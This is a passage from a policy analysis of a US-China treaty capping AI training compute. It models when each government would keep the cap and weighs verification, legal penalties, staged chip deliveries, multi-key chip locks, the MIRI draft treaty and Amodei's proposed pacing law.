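| Both | 0.9 | 2 | 3.67 | Yes |

Verification alone adds 0.83 to the bare deal's score, and the legal penalty alone adds 1.00. Together they add 2.63, more than their separate effects combined, because a government faces the penalty only if someone detects the breach, and verification makes detection more likely.

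The result depends heavily on C, which nobody has measured. If C were 1 instead of 2, the combined version would reach only 2.77 and fail. It needs a C of at least 1.26, about 60 percent of what the deal's whole future is worth to the state. Finke expects reputation to be the main reason great powers would keep to a limit on AI training, unless they can shut off each other's chips. If reputation has little effect, as Patell and Guest suspect, C has to come from courts or from penalties that the two governments set in advance.

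The table also assumes that both governments expect to renew the cap. If each period is a year and they know the cap will end for good after the second, R is zero in that last year and the combined version scores only 1.8. The temptation to cheat also shrinks, because a government that starts a run six months before the end gains a head start of at most six months.

### What each device would add

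Six devices could strengthen the cap. The setup times are rough estimates, based on earlier laws and agreements where there are any.

| Device | Who must agree | Time to set up | Effect in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation that fixes the cap at home | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both houses; in China, the Communist Party's leadership | Months to years | Raises C, and R if the deal lasts longer |
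| Congressional review before the president leaves | Congress and the president, once | About three months for the 2015 law on the Iran deal | Lowers T for an open exit |
| Automatic penalties | Both governments, and Congress if the president is to have no power to waive them | Months | Raises C |
| Staged chip deliveries | The US Commerce Department and Beijing | Weeks | Raises C for China; may also raise T |
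| Standing technical body | Both governments | Nine months to four years | Raises p and keeps the cap useful |
| Chips that need keys from several states | Both governments, chip designers and factories | Probably several years | Lowers T and raises p |

A statute would let American courts enforce the cap against laboratories, and it might also make the deal last longer. If the statute raised the deal's chance of surviving each period from 75 to 85 percent, R would be 3.26. With good verification, p × R would then be 2.93, almost enough without any legal penalty.

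The most likely failure is that the bill never becomes law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Trump might sign a law that carried out his own deal with Xi. Speed would still be a problem, because legislating becomes difficult if passing a bill takes longer than a model generation, as Leicht (2026) warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*.

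Congress reviewed the Iran nuclear deal for 60 days before sanctions relief could begin. A law could require a similar 60-day wait before a president abandons the cap. Congress could vote in that time, but under *INS v. Chadha* (1983) it could not cancel the president's decision without sending him a bill, which he could veto. The delay would be more useful than the vote, because it would give China time to prepare its own training run. A president might still ignore the law, as the Trump administration did when it left the Open Skies Treaty.

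An automatic penalty would work like the UN sanctions snapback on Iran, which no single government could veto. A tariff or a halt to chip licences could take effect 30 days after a finding of breach unless both governments agreed to stop it. The difficulty is that each government would have to let someone else declare it in breach. A penalty can also be too severe to use, as snapback was for years. Penalties that started with a small tariff would be easier to trigger over a minor breach.

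Staged chip deliveries would give Beijing something to lose by cheating, but less after each delivery. Suppose Washington delivers eight equal batches over the two years, each worth 0.3 to China on the scale of the test. At the start, China would lose 2.4 if Washington caught it cheating. After four deliveries it would lose 1.2, slightly less than the 1.26 that the combined version needs. Washington could save the largest batch for last, but then Beijing would have to trust it to deliver. The scheme also puts no pressure on the United States, and it fails if Beijing keeps blocking American chips at its border.

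A technical body would handle ambiguous cases before they turned into accusations. In the 1970s the Soviet Union complained that covers over American missile silos blocked its satellites' view. The two governments discussed this in a private joint commission for their arms agreements, and the United States later made the covers smaller. An AI body could likewise ask why a data center's power use had jumped. Setting one up can take months or years. The International Atomic Energy Agency's statute came into force nine months after governments approved it in 1956, but the body that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention began work more than four years after the first countries signed. Either government could also stop the body's work by withholding money or staff.

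### Chips that need several keys

None of these devices would stop a leader who was determined to leave openly and could withstand the consequences, but a lock on the chips might. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would put a security processor next to each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant casing. The processor could prove what the chip had computed and enforce rules on what it computed next. If each chip also needed a new licence every month, signed by both governments, a country that abandoned the cap would soon have no working chips to race with. If this cut T from 3 to 1, even the bare deal, with its score of 1.04, would only just hold.

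Both sides would have to trust the lock, and Aarne and Petrie (2025, Part III) consider three ways to achieve that. Governments could review an existing commercial design, but manufacturers did not build those designs to withstand a hostile state. They could design a new processor together and justify every choice to each other, which would make it harder to insert a hidden backdoor. Or each bloc could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock whenever the two gave different outputs, so a backdoor in one would be useless unless the other had it too. Aarne and Petrie think this duplication might raise the added cost of security from roughly 5 percent of the chip's cost to roughly 10 percent. Even this design would need a casing that both sides trusted, perhaps one enclosure inside another.

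Factories would need monitoring as well. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one in every thousand finished devices in great detail. If a manufacturer slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a government would need about 40,000 chips to finish a run of 10²⁷ operations within two years, and the sample would almost certainly include some of them. But this testing would not catch chips that someone tampered with afterward, and a thief who wanted only to copy a powerful model might need to compromise just one device.

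The locks could also become a weapon in other disputes. A government could refuse to renew licences during a quarrel over tariffs, shutting down its rival's hospitals and banks along with its laboratories. Limiting the locks to large training runs would reduce that danger but would also leave a country that quit the deal with more working chips.

Older chips are another gap, because none of the roughly 20 million advanced AI chips already in the world has such a lock. New chips would soon outnumber them, but the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Designing, testing and manufacturing the new processors would probably take longer than a first two-year cap lasts, so that cap would have to rely on inspectors and penalties. At best, it could provide time to build the locks for the next cap.

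### The draft treaty

Several proposals combine verification with legal force. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full treaty text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It caps training at 10²⁴ operations, which is a thousand times lower than the cap imagined here and about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used. Scher and colleagues set the cap so low because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous.

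Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and the developer would have to report its code and data beforehand. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, a restriction the institute's researchers consider regrettable but necessary.

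Under a cap on "any single training run", a company could train a model up to the limit, then start a second run that continues from the first. The draft also narrows this loophole by setting a smaller cap of 10²³ operations on further training of an existing model.

An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would decide by consensus. This is a serious weakness because challenge inspections of suspected secret sites need the council's approval. Either country could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote against it. A council of two could adopt a similar rule and let an inspection proceed unless both members voted to stop it.

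If the council deadlocked, enforcement would fall to individual governments. A member with credible evidence of a forbidden program could take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centers. The other members would promise not to retaliate. This would make C in the test very large, but it would be hard to believe, because a nuclear power's promise to accept foreign air strikes on its own territory would be less credible than its promise to keep to the cap.

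Scher and colleagues' draft would let a country withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that year it would have to hand over its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. A country that was leaving in order to race would have little reason to give up its chips first. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the draft, including chip licences that several governments must approve, switches that let each side permanently shut down the other's clusters, and moving data centers to third countries. Finke's notice period is four months because of the risk that an outsider catches up. The draft handles that risk by denying outsiders chips and, if necessary, disrupting their programs.

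They acknowledge that governments are not ready to sign, and they outline a staged approach. The two countries would begin with a joint declaration and limited tracking of chips. Later they would tell each other in confidence where their data centers are and give notice of large training runs. These steps would raise p before either side had given up much.

### Changing the cap and lifting it

A cap written into law can be wrong from the start or go out of date. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁷ operations two years after the cap began would produce a model as capable as one that took about 9 × 10²⁷ at the start. To keep permitted models equally capable, the two governments would have to lower the cap to about 1.1 × 10²⁶. The hidden site with 10,000 chips could then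 finish a forbidden run in under eleven months instead of eight years.

Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change the threshold at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This allows a quick response without letting one official permanently change the deal. It also gives each government a monthly chance to restore the old number, and a country that had just planned a large training run would probably use it.

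Leicht objects to compute limits for a different reason. They are easy to measure and agree on, but they seem fairly easy to game. Leicht would follow them with safety standards that a model must meet before development continues, and limits on the speed of progress. Both are closer to what governments worry about, but much harder for a rival to check.

Finke considers how such an agreement should loosen. Meeting a relaxation condition raises the limit, while meeting a termination condition ends the agreement. None of the earlier treaties Finke examined, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, specified what success would bring it to an end. Their exit terms mostly cover members that leave before the goal is met.

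A fixed date for lifting the cap is easy to check and has plenty of precedent, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer, and laboratories would spend the final months preparing to race. A period without AI accidents is also fairly easy to check, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident. Finke rates progress in safety as the most accurate guide, but it is hard to define. In one test, people spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from an AI system, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. If the cap had depended on the private test, governments would have lifted it too early.

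Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice of relaxation conditions. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would propose them. If the members could not agree on any, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. This avoids writing a bad condition into the original text, but a government that wanted to race could reject every proposal and then refuse the extension. A cap that continued until both sides agreed to change it would remove that option, but it would also make each side more cautious about signing.

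### A law in one country

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a law for the United States alone. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) set out three steps: outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed the law, which would include risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators with access like that of employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and controls on how fast the whole industry advances.

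According to Stanton, the government could use a defined administrative process to block a model's training as well as its release. This may be the most valuable part for an international deal. Under such a law, a president who promised Beijing a compute cap would not have to rely on doubtful emergency powers, and resident evaluators would already be in place to report what laboratories were doing.

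The proposed speed limit is a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build its successor. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 for itself. The company also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, so they are promises that Anthropic can drop. He argues for a law because a single company's defection could endanger the public even if all the others behaved well.

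Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and AI companies to stay liable in court for harm they cause through carelessness. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports both proposals but calls Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate". State laws and liability would make the restraint harder to undo, because they would remain in place if Congress weakened the federal law.

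The law would not bind China, so Amodei proposes slowing Chinese laboratories by denying them chips, chipmaking equipment and remote access to data centers. This would protect the American lead, but it would rule out staged chip deliveries and give Beijing no reason to accept a cap of its own. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restricting its Chinese competitors, although the law would regulate Anthropic too. American laboratories may not resist the law. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day.

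If the United States alone legislated a compute cap, American companies would have to obey it while Chinese companies would not. Congress could make the cap conditional on Chinese compliance. But if the president decided whether China was complying, he could end the cap as easily as he can let a waiver lapse. If a joint technical body decided instead, China might block a finding against itself. Even if both countries passed identical laws, China's commitment would be weaker because Beijing could reverse its law more easily.

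Leicht thinks Congress and the executive branch may soon restrict AI even without a deal, because the American lead is large enough. A one-sided law can last as long as the lead stays large enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

### A leader's reasons to stay free

The leading country gives up more under a shared cap than its rival does. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead as a drawback of their treaty. This lowers the deal's value to Washington in every period of the test. If the cap were worth half as much to the United States as the base case assumes, R would be 1.04, and even the version with verification and legal costs would fail, with a score of about 2.7. Washington would then have reason to break the cap, or to reject the locks and inspectors that would make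 breaking it harder.

Amodei makes a related argument against a full pause. He considers one infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he supports slowing down, because he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. A government that agreed would value the cap more. If it valued the cap one and a half times as much as in the base case, R would be 3.12, and with good verification the deal would score 2.8 before any legal penalty.

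The same country could therefore refuse the cap or insist on it, depending on how dangerous its leaders think AI is. Finke notes that governments that feared nuclear war accepted inspections they might otherwise have found too expensive or intrusive. Trump's opposition to strong regulation suggests that Washington does not yet fear AI in that way.
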